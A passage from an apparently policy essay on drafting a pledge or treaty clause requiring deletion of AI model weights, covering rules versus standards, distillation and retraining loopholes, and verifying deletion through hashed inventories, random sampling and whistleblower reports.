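A ratio also doesn't show how many people could afford the repair. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train. A damaged copy with a recovery cost of 0.3 would be exempt, and repairing it would cost about $23 million. If repair costs fell threefold each year, the same repair would cost less than $1 million after three years. A treaty might therefore need a second limit in dollars or operations.

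### A fixed list or a functional test

In law, the content of a rule is settled in advance, while an official or judge supplies the content of a standard afterwards. "Do not drive above 50 km/h" is a rule, and "do not drive dangerously" is a standard. The legal economist Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act.

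For a deletion pledge, this favours a list for the common files. Drafters write the list once, and engineers then apply it to thousands of files. If each of 10,000 files needed a recovery test at $1,000, the developer would spend $10 million to classify files that a list could have classified for almost nothing. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of, and a holder can read it as a guide to what it may keep. A list written before anyone had saved checkpoints layer by layer might cover none of the scattered pieces. The functional test is worth its higher cost for these rarer files.

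Although paragraph 2 gives a number, 0.25, it works as a standard rather than a rule until somebody measures the file. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, and most of the content here is decided late. An annex that classifies 2-bit copies in advance would turn that part of the test into a rule.

It was hard to know the answer in advance in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). US gun law covers any weapon that someone may "readily" convert to fire. The agency that enforces the law decided that this could include kits of parts sold for home assembly. It said it would consider the time, ease, expertise and equipment needed, and whether any missing parts were available. When the agency tested one popular kit, a person who had never seen it before built a working pistol in 21 minutes.

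The court upheld the agency's rule against a claim that no kit could ever qualify. It reasoned that the statute gives starter guns as an example of weapons, and a person without special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour, so a kit that takes no more effort also counts. The court did not decide how incomplete a kit must be before the law stops covering it. It compared that question to asking when a heap of sand stops being a heap as you remove grains.

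Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but warned that a business acting in good faith might have "substantial difficulty" telling which kits qualify. Most penalties require proof that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, which reduces the unfairness. Justice Sotomayor replied that a manufacturer in doubt can ask the agency to classify its product first.

Drafters of a pledge can borrow all of this. They can name an example, such as a 2-bit copy, and cover anything at least as easy to restore. They can let the holder ask for a ruling and keep the file locked until the answer comes. If the holder doesn't ask and can't show what recovery would cost, the pledge should cover the file by default. The EU's one-third rule also has a default for missing information, a fixed threshold for companies that don't know the original model's compute.

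Justice Thomas objected in dissent that, under the agency's rule, the legal status of an unfinished piece of metal could depend on the seller's marketing materials. The combination rule is open to a similar objection, because an adapter's status depends on what other people have. Under a deletion pledge, the holder could lawfully keep an adapter until someone leaked its base. The holder's duty can fairly start only when it learns of the leak, as in paragraph 6 for files found later.

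### Where the definition should stop

A company can delete every file the clause covers and still recover much of the model's ability. It could train a new model on the old one's saved answers, or repeat the original training with the same data and code. Its engineers also remember which methods worked.

The case for covering distilled models is strongest when the parties are concerned about a particular capability. If a model can design dangerous pathogens, a copy trained to imitate it may be almost as dangerous, even though it contains none of the original weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways to get around compute thresholds.

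Data and code are a weaker case, because a holder with only these must still repeat the whole training run. Measured in compute, the recovery cost is therefore 1. The holder does avoid collecting the data and repeating the failed experiments, which may save a lot, and can be fairly sure that the second attempt will work.

Even so, the definition should exclude all of these, and separate obligations should cover them. It is hard to say which models count as distilled, because text written by popular chatbots is all over the web and thousands of unrelated models have learned a little from it. Tests that compare weights would find no trace of distillation into a separately trained model. Developers also use the same data and code for many models, so deleting them to keep one model from being rebuilt would stop work on the others. Finally, an engineer cannot certify under oath what colleagues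 remember about how they trained a model.

Separate duties can fit each case:

| What remains | Possible obligation |
|---|---|
| Saved answers | Delete collections made for training, and make no more after the counting date |
| Distilled models | Declare those that the holder trained to imitate the Model, and delete them if they have the prohibited capability |
| Data and code | Do not use them to rebuild the Model for a stated number of years |
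| Staff knowledge | Keep the methods confidential, without barring anyone from other work |

This division also matches what outsiders may be able to check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually verify rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, though many of the tools do not exist yet. Repeating a frontier training run would be work on that scale. Restoring a model from a retained file usually would not, since even Olmo 3 Think's complete post-training took only nine days. Outsiders therefore have some prospect of verifying a ban on retraining, but they would have to find a retained file on a disk. Distillation falls between the two, because a small imitation may need too few chips for anyone to notice.

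A treaty needs the separate obligations, because without them a member could delete the model and lawfully have an equivalent a few months later. A court may need fewer of them. If a company held stolen weights, the court can order it to delete everything derived from them and still leave it free to build its own model with its own data.

### What a rival could learn from an inventory

To apply the clause, the holder needs a complete inventory of its files, and someone else needs to see enough of that inventory to check it. A full list would be useful to a competitor. The size of an optimizer file reveals roughly how many weights the model has. The number and dates of the checkpoints show how long training took and when it went wrong. Adapter names may identify customers, and a thief could use the storage locations to find the files. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough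 restraint could compromise sensitive information, and they include models, data and code in what verification must protect.

The holder can split the declaration into a public summary and a confidential full inventory. The summary would give only the number of files in each broad category, the counting date and the deadline. The holder, or a custodian that both sides trust, would keep the inventory. On the counting date, the holder would give the other party a hash of every entry. It should add a long random string to each entry before hashing, because a rival could otherwise guess likely entries, such as "final checkpoint, Frankfurt", and check whether the hashes match.

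The inspector would then choose entries at random, and the holder would reveal them and show that each file had been at the stated place and was now gone. The hashes prevent the holder from rewriting an entry after learning which the inspector had chosen. If 1 per cent of the entries in a long inventory are false and the inspector can recognise a false one, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A rival would learn the details of 300 files instead of 10,000, and the parties could limit disclosure further by letting only the custodian see the revealed entries.

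Sampling checks only what the holder declared. Baker and colleagues consider it harder to find what a party has not declared, and suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, among other methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden copy and how loyal they are. A whistleblower can also reveal trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports private and narrow in scope. An employee could, for example, tell the custodian that an undeclared checkpoint exists and where it is, without describing how the company trained it.
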